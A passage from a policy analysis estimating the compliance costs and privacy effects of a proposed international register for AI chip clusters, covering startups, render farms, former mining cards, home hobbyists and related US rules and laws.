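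Even the largest users often rent computing power. According to the State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, Anthropic has leased Colossus 1, a large cluster owned by xAI and SpaceX, since May 2026. For small firms, the best evidence comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), a study of tens of thousands of customers of a global cloud provider. It notes that startups tend to use the cloud as their only information technology.

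This suggests that most startups would have nothing to register. However, the data are from 2015 to 2021 and cover computing in general, and AI companies may have more reason to buy servers. Khandelwal and colleagues found that, for universities, owning an eight-chip server can cost much less than reserving one in the cloud for five years. A startup that trains models around the clock would also benefit from owning. None of these sources gives the number of firms with one to ten servers, so the number affected could be in the hundreds or many thousands.

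The regime would still affect firms that rent chips. Inspectors can't establish what a cloud provider's chips are doing without learning something about its customers' work. A customer that rented one B200 server could, in less than a week, reach the 10²² operations that require approval, and would then have to provide its code and training data. The provider would probably also pass on some of its own costs, though spread across many customers.

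The firms that own a few servers are likely to include AI startups, hospitals, biotechnology and robotics companies, and trading firms. NVIDIA markets the DGX B200, its version of the eight-chip server, to "businesses of any size", but the machine draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, and few ordinary offices have the power and cooling for that. Many owners therefore probably already rent space in a commercial data centre, and their servers would not have to move if that data centre became a declared facility.

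In a shared data centre, three tenants with one H100 server each would together form a covered cluster, as research groups that share a building can. Each tenant might not know what the others own. The data centre's operator could more easily compile the inventory, but it would need the tenants' serial numbers and the right to demand them. A national law could solve this by making the operator responsible for the declaration.

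The effect of inspection also varies with the business. A biotechnology company that trains models overnight would lose little if its server were in another city. A trading firm may care more about who sees its code than about where its chips are, since a trading model loses value once competitors can copy it. The draft's safeguards for trade secrets would help trace a leak but not undo it. A hospital that runs a diagnostic model on its only server would worry most about the inspectorate's power to switch it off.

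The 14-day notice could also delay repairs. If national law applied it to every transfer, a firm would have to wait for approval to send a failed chip back to the manufacturer, and perhaps also to receive its replacement. A startup with only one server would have to rent computing or go without for at least two weeks, while a company with a thousand servers would lose only 0.1% of its capacity. Letting firms report like-for-like repairs afterwards would remove most of this burden without making chips much harder to track.

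### Small cloud hosts

Some firms with a few servers rent them out. They would have to register their hardware like any other owner, and a government that wanted to know who was using the chips might also require them to identify their customers. The United States has proposed a customer identification rule for cloud providers, though for a different purpose and with no chip-based threshold.

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that American firms renting out computing capacity over the internet ("infrastructure as a service") verify the identity of every foreign customer. Providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The official analysis, in the Federal Register (2024), estimates each firm's costs from assumed working hours and average wages.

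| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule (once) | $1,806 | $1,806 |
| Designing an identification programme (once) | $9,440 | $9,440 |
| Checking new customers (each year) | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Updating the programme (each year) | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Certifying it to the department (each year) | $1,729 | $3,617 |

A provider would therefore spend about $11,000 to start and between $10,500 and $82,000 a year after that. A provider with foreign resellers would spend another $15,730 at the start and at least another $4,000 a year. Checking each new account costs only $39, for 20 minutes of work. In the low estimate, which assumes 100 new foreign accounts a year, almost two-thirds of the annual cost would remain even if the provider had no new customers.

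The department put the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many firms the rule would affect. Its low estimate of 25 firms assumes there are no domestic resellers, while its high estimate of 1,837 adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country. Of these resellers, 99% have 500 employees or fewer. The department thought most of the resellers would not be affected, so the upper cost estimate is probably much too high, but the number of small hosts is just as uncertain for a chip register.

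However, the official estimate for each firm may be too low, because it counts only accounts subject to the rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* points out that providers would have to track the identities of all their customers, not just the foreign ones. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign until it has asked them. The estimate also leaves out the business a small host might lose if the extra step drives away customers who now sign up with an email address and a payment card.

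The proposal would have reduced the burden by letting providers adopt another provider's programme instead of designing their own, and by letting some apply for an exemption. Shared programmes seem especially useful for small hosts because they cut the cost of design, which is the largest initial expense. A chip register could reduce the burden in a similar way by offering a standard form.

The Department of Commerce accepted comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and had not issued a final rule by January 2025. The executive order on AI, which had called for the reports on AI training and the duties for foreign resellers, was revoked that month. The duty to verify foreign customers came from a separate order of January 2021. Because no firm has had to comply with the proposal, the only figures for its costs are official forecasts.

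### Fixed costs and the size of the firm

Many of these tasks take about as long for a small firm as for a large one. A lawyer needs the same ten hours to read a rule whether the client has one server or a thousand. If the customer checks are left out, since most owners would not need to do them, the Commerce Department's figures are a rough guide to what a chip register might cost.

Suppose that an installed eight-chip server costs $400,000, half of what 16 H100s would cost at Rahman's prices, and that checking each server's serial numbers and connections takes a manager one hour a year, at the department's rate of $118 an hour. The table uses the low estimate of annual costs for the small owner and the high estimate for the large one, whose affairs are likely to be more complicated.

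| | One server | A thousand servers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of hardware | $400,000 | $400 million |
| Learning the rules and designing a procedure | $11,246 | $11,246 |
| Updating and certifying | $6,601 | $43,241 |
| Time spent on individual servers | $118 | $118,000 |
| Total in the first year | $17,965 | $172,487 |
| Share of hardware cost | 4.5% | 0.04% |

The small owner pays about a hundred times as much as the large owner in proportion to its hardware, although the large owner pays almost ten times as much in total. If the small owner's annual costs matched the high estimate, its first-year share would be nearly 14%. A one-page online declaration could reduce that share to well under 1%. None of these figures includes the cost of moving the server, renting space for it or hosting inspectors. The percentages would be smaller for a more expensive server.

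In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, a study of regulation in general, Trebbi and Zhang estimated the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to regulatory work, such as preparing reports for an agency. The share was highest in firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. The smallest firms therefore spent a smaller share of their wages on compliance than the largest did.

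In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Trebbi, Zhang and Michael Simkovic attribute this pattern to two opposing causes. Fixed costs favour large firms, which can employ specialists, but the smallest firms spend less because many rules exempt them or apply to them in a lighter form. MIRI's draft has no such concession for small firms above the threshold. A company of ten people with one B200 server would have the same formal duties as a company with 100,000 chips. The main reason for small firms' low costs would therefore be missing, so the pattern does not contradict the worked example.

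According to the brief, the study does not separately measure the cost of setting up a compliance system, including the time spent learning the rules. For a new register, that could be a large part of the first year's work. The brief also reports that the average firm spends between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill on complying with all regulation. If the company of ten had a payroll of $1.5 million, the $17,965 in the example would be 1.2% of it. The register alone would then cost nearly as much as the lower estimate for all regulation, though only in the first year.

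The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, is a useful comparison because it imposed record-keeping and security duties on firms of every size. Demirer and colleagues compared European firms with similar American ones before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. Two years later, the European firms were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing than the American firms. The researchers calculate that the European firms responded as if the cost of data had risen by 22%, with smaller increases for larger firms.

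The same study also gives supporters of regulation a good argument. Production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data accounts for a small part of what most firms spend. A chip register might likewise add little to the costs of a hospital or a trading firm with one server. It would add proportionally more to an AI startup's costs, since computing is one of its main expenses. The estimate also covers only running costs and excludes any effect on innovation, where a burden on startups would matter most.

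Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, looked at profits instead. They compared companies outside the EU according to how much their industries sold to European consumers, and found that the GDPR reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1% but left their sales unchanged. Smaller companies bore most of the burden. A 2022 draft of the paper reported an 8% fall in profits across all industries, and almost double that for small technology companies. The published version is the better guide, although Frey and Presidente caution that even its results may not be entirely due to the law.

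They also found that the effect on profits faded a year after enforcement began, which suggests that much of the cost came from adjusting to the new rules. Firms had two years to prepare for the GDPR, but would have 120 days under MIRI's draft. In that time, a startup would have to learn the rules, list its hardware and perhaps find another facility for its server, while larger companies were looking for space in the same facilities.

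## Render farms and former cryptocurrency miners

A business can also cross the threshold without owning any data-centre chips, because MIRI's draft includes graphics processors in its definition of AI chips. Render farms and cryptocurrency miners use large numbers of consumer graphics cards. A few dozen of the newest cards match 16 H100s in theoretical speed, so it makes sense to count them. The case for counting old mining cards is much weaker, because a collection of them could exceed the memory limit while computing only about as fast as one H100.

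### What the cards do

A render farm turns three-dimensional scenes into images for films, advertisements and building designs. Its software calculates how light falls on every surface in a frame, and the farm splits the frames among its machines. Traditional farms mainly use ordinary processors, as Nguyen (2026) of the rental company iRender explains. According to NVIDIA's *Visual Effects Multiplier*, a single animated film can take more than 50,000 processor cores.

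Newer farms use graphics cards and can be much smaller. Super Renders Farm, a commercial rendering service, normally supplies 20 machines with RTX 5090 cards to a studio with 10 to 20 artists. With one card in each machine, such a farm would have 8.5 H100-equivalents and 640 GB of memory and would not have to register. With two cards in each, it would exceed the speed limit.

Cryptocurrency miners used the same kind of card to earn money from Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Computers competed to guess a number, and the winner added the next batch of transactions to the public record and received new coins. McDonald (2021) explains in *Ethereum Emissions* that the network adjusted the difficulty so that someone succeeded about every 13 seconds. The calculation needed a lot of memory, which suited consumer graphics cards. Each card could guess independently, so miners didn't need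 fast connections between cards.

Most miners operated on a small scale. McDonald examined one mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings, which had about 70,000 active machines a day in late 2021. About 31% of the machines appeared to have a single card, and most of the computing power came from machines with about six cards. Six RTX 3090s have only 144 GB of memory in total. But the mining company Hut 8 bought between 20,000 and 60,000 cards in 2021. The pool's data count machines, not owners, so they don't show how many people had hundreds of cards.

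Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, in a change known as the Merge. Since then, people who pledge coins they own have approved the transactions without using graphics cards.

### How many cards reach each limit

NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* advertises a speed of 3,352 trillion operations per second for the card. This figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, so the speed that counts under the draft is half as high, at 1,676 trillion. That gives each card a TPP of 1,676 × 4 = 6,704. The speed limit of 253,440 divided by 6,704 is 37.8, so the 38th card crosses the limit.

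The table's speed figures for the RTX 4090 and 3090 are approximate. They are based on Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*, which lists the 5090 as 27% faster than the 4090, and the 4090 as 132% faster than the 3090, in ordinary graphics calculations. The RTX PRO 6000, a professional card, uses the same chip design as the 5090 but has three times the memory, according to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*.

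| Card | Memory (GB) | H100-equivalents per card | Cards needed to exceed the speed limit | Cards needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 0.42 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 0.33 | about 48 | 54 |
| RTX 3090 | 24 | 0.14 | about 112 | 54 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 96 | about 0.5 | more than 30 | 14 |
| AMD RX 580 | 8 | 0.006 | 2,566 | 161 |

Companies that rent out rendering machines would reach these numbers quickly. iRender's *Blender Render Farm Service* offers servers with up to eight RTX 5090s, and five such servers in one building would exceed the speed limit. Studios have a reason to buy cards with more memory, because a scene that doesn't fit in a card's memory renders more slowly. Super Renders Farm describes the 4090's 24 GB as too little for many professional scenes. As studios upgrade, fewer cards will be enough to put a farm on the register.

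### An old mining farm

The RX 580, a card from 2017, was popular with miners. In November 2021 it accounted for 33% of the AMD cards that ran HiveOS, a program for managing mining machines, or about 15% of all the program's cards. A farm with 161 of them has 1,288 GB of memory, just over the limit. But TechPowerUp lists the card's speed as 6.175 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the whole farm performs 994 trillion, compared with 990 trillion for one H100. (The card is equally fast on 32-bit numbers, so if the authorities used that format, the farm would count as two H100-equivalents.)

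The RX 580 uses GDDR5, an ordinary type of graphics memory, as Gigabyte's *Radeon™ RX 580 D5 8G* shows. The owner would have to register only if MIRI's memory test covers all accelerator memory, not just high-bandwidth memory. Under that broader reading, someone with RTX 3090s would reach the threshold at 54 cards instead of about 112.

Even the comparison with one H100 overstates what the farm could do. At half its theoretical speed, the farm would take about 233 days to perform the 10²² operations at which monitoring begins, and 64 years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. In practice it would probably be much slower.

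Graphics cards that train a model together have to keep exchanging the adjustments they make to it. For a model with a billion parameters, one set of adjustments takes up 2 GB in a 16-bit format, and sending it over a 1 gigabit per second connection takes 16 seconds. Exchanging data less often reduces the delay but doesn't remove it. Mining machines also tend to have slow connections between their cards, because mining didn't require faster ones.

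The total of 1,288 GB is also misleading, because the memory is split across 161 cards. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so an RX 580 can hold a model with about 500 million parameters, and an H100 can hold one with about 5 billion. A model with more than 500 million parameters would have to be divided among several RX 580s, which makes the slow connections matter even more.

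The old cards are also inefficient. At their rated 185 watts each, 161 of them would draw about 30 kilowatts, enough to power 30 H100s by the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Someone who wanted to train a model in secret would have little reason to choose such a farm, which costs more to run and is easier to notice than a single modern server.

Registration could cost more than the hardware is worth. If the cards sold for $100 each, the farm would be worth $16,100, less than the first-year cost of $17,965 for a small owner in the previous section's worked example. An agreement could avoid this by applying the memory test only to cards with at least 24 GB each. That would leave out the RX 580s but still cover 14 RTX PRO 6000s, which have much more memory per card and are far better suited to AI.

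### Where the mining cards went

*GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), a post on a personal blog, estimates that miners had to find a use for roughly 20 million cards in 2022. No exact count exists, but the estimate is plausible. A week before the Merge, the network was making about 874 trillion guesses per second. Across 20 million cards, that is about 44 million per card, and the fastest cards managed about 100 million. The Block's *What’s left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022) gives estimates of the cards' total value ranging from $7.9 billion to $20 billion.

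Many miners had already sold their cards by then. According to PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful*, these sales helped halve the price of many cards during 2022. Others switched to smaller cryptocurrencies. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) found in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* that, at the peak, computing power equal to at least 41% of Ethereum's had moved to other coins. More than five months later, only 12% remained, and mining income per unit of computing power had fallen by about 88%.

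This was close to what the industry had expected. In *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, Harper forecast that about 16% of the equipment would move to other coins in the long run. He expected small miners to sell or scrap the rest, while industrial miners might find other uses for theirs. None of these sources gives separate figures for resale and scrap, so they don't show how many old cards still work or how many are held in one place.

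Some mining cards went into AI. Bitpro, a broker of mining equipment, estimated that 5% to 15% of mining cards could be reused for AI and related work such as computer vision, according to Bloomberg's *AI Needs Specialized Processors. Crypto Miners Say They Have Them* (2023). If there were 20 million cards, that would be 1 to 3 million, but owners may have converted far fewer.

The Canadian mining company Hive is the clearest case of conversion. It had 38,000 NVIDIA cards, which it planned to offer through rental marketplaces and directly to companies for rendering and other work. Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing* reports that a first trial brought in revenue at a rate of more than $1 million a year. To expand, Hive had to put the cards into servers with faster processors and more storage, and it ordered $6 million worth. The conversion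 took money and time, and an inspectorate could look for purchases of this kind.

Former miners had their greatest success in AI with new chips. *From Bitcoin Mining to AI* (Pandey, 2024) reports that Hive bought 96 H100s in early 2024. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner and still earned 61% of its 2022 revenue from mining. In 2024 it made $1.9 billion, mostly by renting NVIDIA's data-centre chips to AI companies. The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025) notes that it was already in this business before the Merge. A threshold based on H100s would cover the new chips anyway, so CoreWeave's history is a weak argument for registering old mining cards. It does show that miners have electricity, buildings and experience useful for AI, which might justify some attention to large mining sites.

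The case for counting recent graphics cards is stronger. The investment firm a16z writes that four to eight RTX 4090s or 5090s cost less than one H100 and can run AI models and train smaller ones. If eight 5090s cost less than one H100, then 38 cost less than five H100s, but in theory they are as fast as 16 H100s. Slow connections between the cards would reduce that advantage in training, but a rule that ignored graphics cards would still give evaders a cheap alternative. Scher and colleagues therefore have good reason to count any hardware that an owner could repurpose.

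### Exempting a use

A studio that only renders films could reasonably ask for an exemption, but the exemption would depend on what its cards were doing, which can change within minutes. An inspector who saw a farm rendering a film one day would know little about what it did the next. GPUMart's *GPU Farm, High-Performance GPU Render Farm* advertises the same RTX 4090 server for rendering and for deep learning, the method behind current AI models. Massed Compute's *VFX Rendering* offers H100s and B200s for rent for rendering, and customers can start a machine in minutes.

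The draft lists methods for telling uses apart, but they apply to registered sites. If a render farm were exempt from monitoring, there would be no monitoring data to confirm that it deserved the exemption. The inspectorate would therefore have to keep some checks on exempt farms, and each available check has drawbacks for rendering.

One method is to restrict the number formats that chips can use, since AI work relies on short formats much more than other work does. This would once have suited rendering, but the newest graphics cards use AI as part of it. In a white paper on its Blackwell graphics cards, NVIDIA describes small neural networks that calculate light, compress surface textures and generate extra frames. One technique trains tiny networks on the card while a game is running. This counts as a training run under the draft's definition, though it is far too small to reach any limit.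 A ban on short formats could disable these features, and an exemption for farms that did no AI work would exclude many modern studios. The visual effects studio Wylie Co., for example, renders its final images on graphics cards and also uses them for AI that removes wires from shots.

Inspectors could instead ask a farm for a record of its jobs, re-render a sample of the frames and compare the rendering time with the farm's electricity use. If a farm drew full power all month but could account for only half of it, inspectors would have a reason to visit. But inspectors would see scenes from unreleased films during these checks, and studios often pay for their own farms to keep such material private.

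Connections between machines are easier to check. Scher and colleagues point out that training needs much faster links than running a finished model, so slow cables can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Rendering needs little communication between machines, and GPUMart's servers come with links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second. An exemption could require links no faster than that, and an inspector could confirm them without seeing any of the studio's work. Inspectors would still need to visit occasionally, because an owner can replace cables in an afternoon. Slow links between servers also would not stop the eight cards inside one server from training a small model together.

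A full exemption from registration therefore seems hard to enforce, but lighter monitoring seems workable. The draft already lets the inspectorate vary its methods according to how likely a site is to be used for AI. A render farm could register its cards, keep its links slow and accept a power meter and a few visits a year, without resident inspectors or cameras. Moving to a declared facility might also disrupt a farm like iRender less than other small firms, since its customers already work by remote desktop on machines in a data centre. A studio with a farm on its own premises would lose more from the move.

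## Individuals with powerful home computers, and the privacy objection

Individuals are far less likely than universities or firms to exceed a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Reaching it would take 38 of NVIDIA's fastest gaming cards, which together draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as 15 ordinary American household circuits can safely supply. The main exception is a new type of desktop computer with a very large memory, because three of them could be enough. Few individuals would therefore have to register. The privacy objection concerns more people, because a government looking for unregistered owners would need information about many people who are under the limit.

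### The largest home machines

Hobbyists who build AI machines mostly want to run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A model runs at a useful speed only if it fits into fast memory, so these buyers often care more about memory than about computing speed. In early 2025 a member of LocalLLaMA, an online forum for the hobby, showed a machine with sixteen RTX 3090s. That October the YouTuber Felix Kjellberg, known as PewDiePie, showed one with eight RTX 4090s, each modified to hold 48 GB, and two smaller cards. Both machines attracted attention for their size, yet both are well under the limits. No one has counted how many people own similar machines.

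| Home set-up | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 32 | none |
| Sixteen RTX 3090s | about 2.2 | 384 | none |
| Eight modified RTX 4090s, two RTX 4000 Adas | about 2.8 | 424 | none |
| Eleven NVIDIA DGX Sparks | about 1.4 | 1,408 | memory |
| Three Mac Studios with 512 GB each | under 0.2 | 1,536 | memory |
| Two NVIDIA DGX Stations | about 7 | about 1,500 | memory, if all shared memory counts |

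The last three rows list computers whose graphics processor and ordinary processor share one pool of memory. Apple's largest Mac Studio had 512 GB and cost about $9,500 when it went on sale in March 2025. In December 2025 the engineer and YouTuber Jeff Geerling tested four linked Mac Studios, on loan from Apple, with 1.5 terabytes of memory in total. He put their price at about $40,000 and used them to run a model with a trillion parameters. If shared memory counts as accelerator memory, anyone with that set-up at home would have to register it.

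These machines train models very slowly. A Mac Studio's graphics processor performs roughly 28 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 900, or 6% of an H100's. Running at half their theoretical speed, three of them would take seven and a half years to perform the 10²² operations at which monitoring begins, and about 750 years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴.

A minimum speed would work better here than a minimum amount of memory per processor. Applying the memory test only to clusters above two H100-equivalents would exempt the Macs and the Sparks, but the test would still cover 17 A100s, which have 5.4 H100-equivalents. A cluster just below the minimum speed would need about 16 years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Restricting the test to processors with at least 24 GB each would exempt old mining cards but not the Macs, which each have far more memory than that.

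The DGX Station is a harder case because it is also fast. Only about a third of its memory is high-bandwidth, so two Stations are over the limit if all the shared memory counts and far below it if only high-bandwidth memory does. NVIDIA designed the machine for offices and laboratories, and few individuals are likely to buy two, but the drafters would need to specify which memory counts to make clear whether those few had to register.

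### The argument over eight GPUs

Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed limit for individuals, about eight unmonitored H100s, has caused more argument than MIRI's limit of 16. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that something would be lost and say the proposal brings them no joy. Some critics thought the limit was a ban on owning more than eight graphics cards of any kind. Defenders replied that it refers to the most advanced data-centre chips of 2024, and that exceeding it leads to monitoring, not confiscation.

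The supplement also argued that controls on H100s would hardly affect the public, because these chips are tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than consumer CPUs, the main processors in personal computers. A critic replied that the comparison should be with consumer graphics cards, because those are what would bring individuals up against the limit, and that an H100 is nowhere near a thousand times faster than those cards.

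Someone who had helped write that text replied and conceded much of the point. He accepted that graphics cards might be the better comparison, and said the gap between an H100 and the best of them is probably less than tenfold. He expected the treaty to classify powerful desktop cards sold for AI as AI chips and control them. But he defended the comparison with ordinary computers as a measure of how much the treaty would burden the public. He thought banning the best consumer graphics cards would not be so bad, while banning laptops would be very costly or impossible.

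The critic was right about the hardware. By TPP, an H100 is about 2.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090, so 19 5090s exceed a limit of eight H100s. At their launch price of $1,999 each, they would cost about $38,000, a seventh of the $270,000 that the supplement gives as the price of nine H100s. The difference in memory is larger, since an H100 has two and a half times as much as a 5090 and five times as much as an RTX 5080. Even so, few hobbyists would want 19 of the fastest gaming cards at home, so the supplement's conclusion that the limit would hamper few people still holds.

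### What a government would need to know

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, David Schneider-Joseph objects to the strict control of the world's computing power that proposals to halt AI would need. He writes that he played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips, which are much less strict, and he still considers some of them justified, along with rules that make sellers identify their customers.

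Supporters of such control often compare AI chips to uranium. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. A government can restrict the supply to power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. Schneider-Joseph argues that chips are different because the chip itself is the general-purpose technology, with many legitimate uses. He spent months looking for a technical method that would single out the dangerous uses while preserving other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

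The privacy objection is strongest against the monitoring of registered clusters, where inspectors have to judge what the chips are doing. It is weaker against a limit on quantity, because a government can count chips without knowing what they compute. Under MIRI's draft, someone with five graphics cards would face no routine checks. But the draft also prohibits small owners from using their chips for banned training, and no one could enforce that without looking at what they run.

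Schneider-Joseph is more worried about how much power the regime would give whoever ran it. He thinks that creating such a position while democracies are weakening could lead to permanent authoritarian rule, which might be worse than extinction. He thinks this risk is probably greater than the one the controls are meant to reduce, but he gives no numbers for either, and the comparison depends on the same disputed estimates of danger as the case for the limit. His point that slowing AI down has its own risks, which supporters ought to count, doesn't depend on those estimates.

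The effect on an individual owner's privacy depends on which powers the regime uses. The register itself would contain little personal information beyond a name, an address and a list of hardware. A leak could still be serious, because a burglar could use the entry for a cluster of 17 H100s to locate half a million dollars' worth of portable goods. Under MIRI's draft, the details would also go to an international inspectorate.

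Routine inspection of homes seems unlikely under the draft, because the owner of a registered cluster would have to move it to a declared facility and use it remotely. Home visits would mostly concern people suspected of hiding chips. But the move would defeat the purpose of many home machines. People often run models themselves so that no company or official can read what they ask, and their machines would be in a building where inspectors check how the chips are used.

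Seller reports would affect many more people. Finding out when a buyer reaches 38 cards requires adding up that buyer's earlier purchases, including those made when the total was far below the limit. In the notes to its draft, MIRI asks states to try to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, which three RTX 5090s exceed. A small studio or a family that bought three gaming computers could therefore appear in sales records, though they would own far too few chips to have to register. This is probably the largest real loss of privacy. A higher reporting level for sales would reduce it, but would also make it easier to collect chips through small purchases.

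Controls built into the chips would affect everyone who bought them, including people with a single card. A chip that refuses certain work restricts its owner's freedom, but it reduces their privacy only if it also reports its location or activity. Software limits on consumer cards have a poor record. In 2021 NVIDIA sold versions of its RTX 30 cards that slowed down when they mined Ethereum, to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had software that removed it almost completely.

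MIRI's own reasoning supports the fear that the rules will expand, since the limit can stay at 16 chips only as long as a ban on research into more efficient training works. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* adds that even after a ban on new models, people could study existing ones and discover more efficient methods that evade monitoring. If that happened, a government that already had a register and sales records could lower the limit much more easily than one starting from nothing.

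### Plan A and the home server

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published a less restrictive proposal, Plan A, in 2026. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree to slow AI development and regulate chips so that neither could cheat. Critics called this a global panopticon. Scott Alexander replied that July in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026).

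As Alexander describes the plan, chip factories, buyers of AI chips and the data centres that house the chips would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would need strong protection against cyberattacks, and software in their chips would eventually let either government stop the work. Centres that train AI would have to publish basic information about it and be able to prove which code they were running.

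Alexander compares the chip rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and admit inspectors, yet a month's supply costs only $14 and the country has not become a dictatorship. He expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few percent, which the general fall in computing costs would soon outweigh. He estimates that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying it is to work there.

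The comparison is useful, but it also supports the critics. Alexander mentions that pharmacies enter each sale of these medicines into a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The final customer is therefore on a list, which is what worries owners of graphics cards. He also concedes that the system produces a lot of paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. That weakens the claim that rules for factories and pharmacies don't affect anyone else.

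His main answer to individuals is that Plan A excludes laptops and phones. Connecting many small chips is so inefficient that the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, even though it used proper AI chips. The plan estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could assemble that many in secret.

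The exclusion depends on how much consumer hardware is produced. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A suggests capping it through tradable permits, redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or combining the two, with no cap on redesigned chips. Production would reach that level in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, although an AI-driven economic boom could bring this forward. Alexander emphasises that buyers would pay a tax and would not need a licence.

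Readers who build their own computers were not reassured. One had used old server parts for a home computer in 2016 because they were much cheaper than equally powerful new hardware, and he feared that a register would put this out of reach. He would accept the rules only if they applied to machines too powerful to run at home, with a limit that rose as technology improved. He thought the rules should never restrict anything that can run from a normal 120-volt socket.

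The readers have a good case on this point. Alexander's list of duties gives no minimum number of chips, so a hobbyist who bought one second-hand H100 would seem to have to register it and get permission before selling it. MIRI's draft would leave that person off the register. But if shared memory counts, it also fails the reader's test of the 120-volt socket, because three Mac Studios draw at most about 800 watts, which one household circuit can easily supply.

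Other readers doubted that anyone could make a useful chip that can't train AI, because graphics and AI both rely on multiplying large tables of numbers. Defenders answered that current AI chips are specialised enough to tell apart from gaming hardware, and that restricting them makes training far more expensive. That is true today, but the redesign would become necessary only if ordinary hardware had become a threat, and by then the distinction might be much less clear. Plan A's promise to leave consumer hardware alone is therefore most reliable for the next few years.

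Hobbyists would probably notice another part of the plan sooner, under which the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander calls this a loss of freedom, though he doubts that companies would still give away models that cost billions of dollars to train. Nobody would search home computers for existing models, but people who bought hardware to run the latest models would have fewer reasons to upgrade.

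### The export rule of January 2026

Alexander also argues that his critics have ignored similar rules already in force. He lists five controls, including laboratory tests of the chips, security standards, identity checks on chip buyers and their customers, and limits on sharing trained models. He writes that the Trump administration introduced all five in January 2026 and that none of Plan A's critics objected.

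The existing controls apply to a narrow group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) concerns licences to export chips such as the H200 to China and Macau. Before it took effect on 15 January, the government presumed it would refuse these applications. Exporters who accept the new conditions now get a case-by-case review. They must describe how the buyer screens its own customers and secures its building, and list remote users connected to certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer may not pass on trained models to undisclosed users without permission. An American laboratory must check every shipment, though it may test only a sample of the chips.

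The rule imposes nothing on someone who buys chips in the United States for use there. It also relaxed an existing restriction, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about 100 more applications a year, with 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total. Alexander mentions later in his essay that the controls were part of a plan to sell chips to China. The controls show that the government can demand such information from large exporters and that few people mind when it does, but they are weak evidence of how the public would react to a register of domestic owners.

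His broader point, that people already accept a good deal of surveillance, is fair. Banks watch ordinary payments for signs of crime, and OpenAI staff discussed whether to alert the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. But several readers replied that existing surveillance is a reason to resist more of it. His argument has little appeal to someone who runs a model at home to avoid such checks.

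### State laws and the US Constitution

In April 2025 Montana became the first American state to pass a right-to-compute law. Under the law, government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Such an interest must be of the highest order, and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The law defines computing resources broadly enough to include any graphics card. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has adopted a model act with much the same test, and legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio introduced their own proposals in 2025.

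A court that accepted MIRI's view of the danger would easily find a compelling interest, but narrow tailoring would be harder to prove. A state would have to explain why its limit needed to cover three Mac Studios, or why a hobbyist's chips had to move to another building when a power meter might be enough. A simple duty to register might survive more easily, since owners could keep and use their hardware. A court might not regard it as a restriction.

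Laws like Montana's can't block a federal register, because federal statutes and treaties override state law, but they could make one harder to run. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't force state officers to carry out a federal programme, in that case background checks on handgun buyers. If Montana refused to help, federal officials would have to find the state's clusters themselves.

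The federal Constitution would matter more, since a treaty can't remove constitutional rights, as the Supreme Court established in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Several other cases suggest which parts of a register would survive a challenge.

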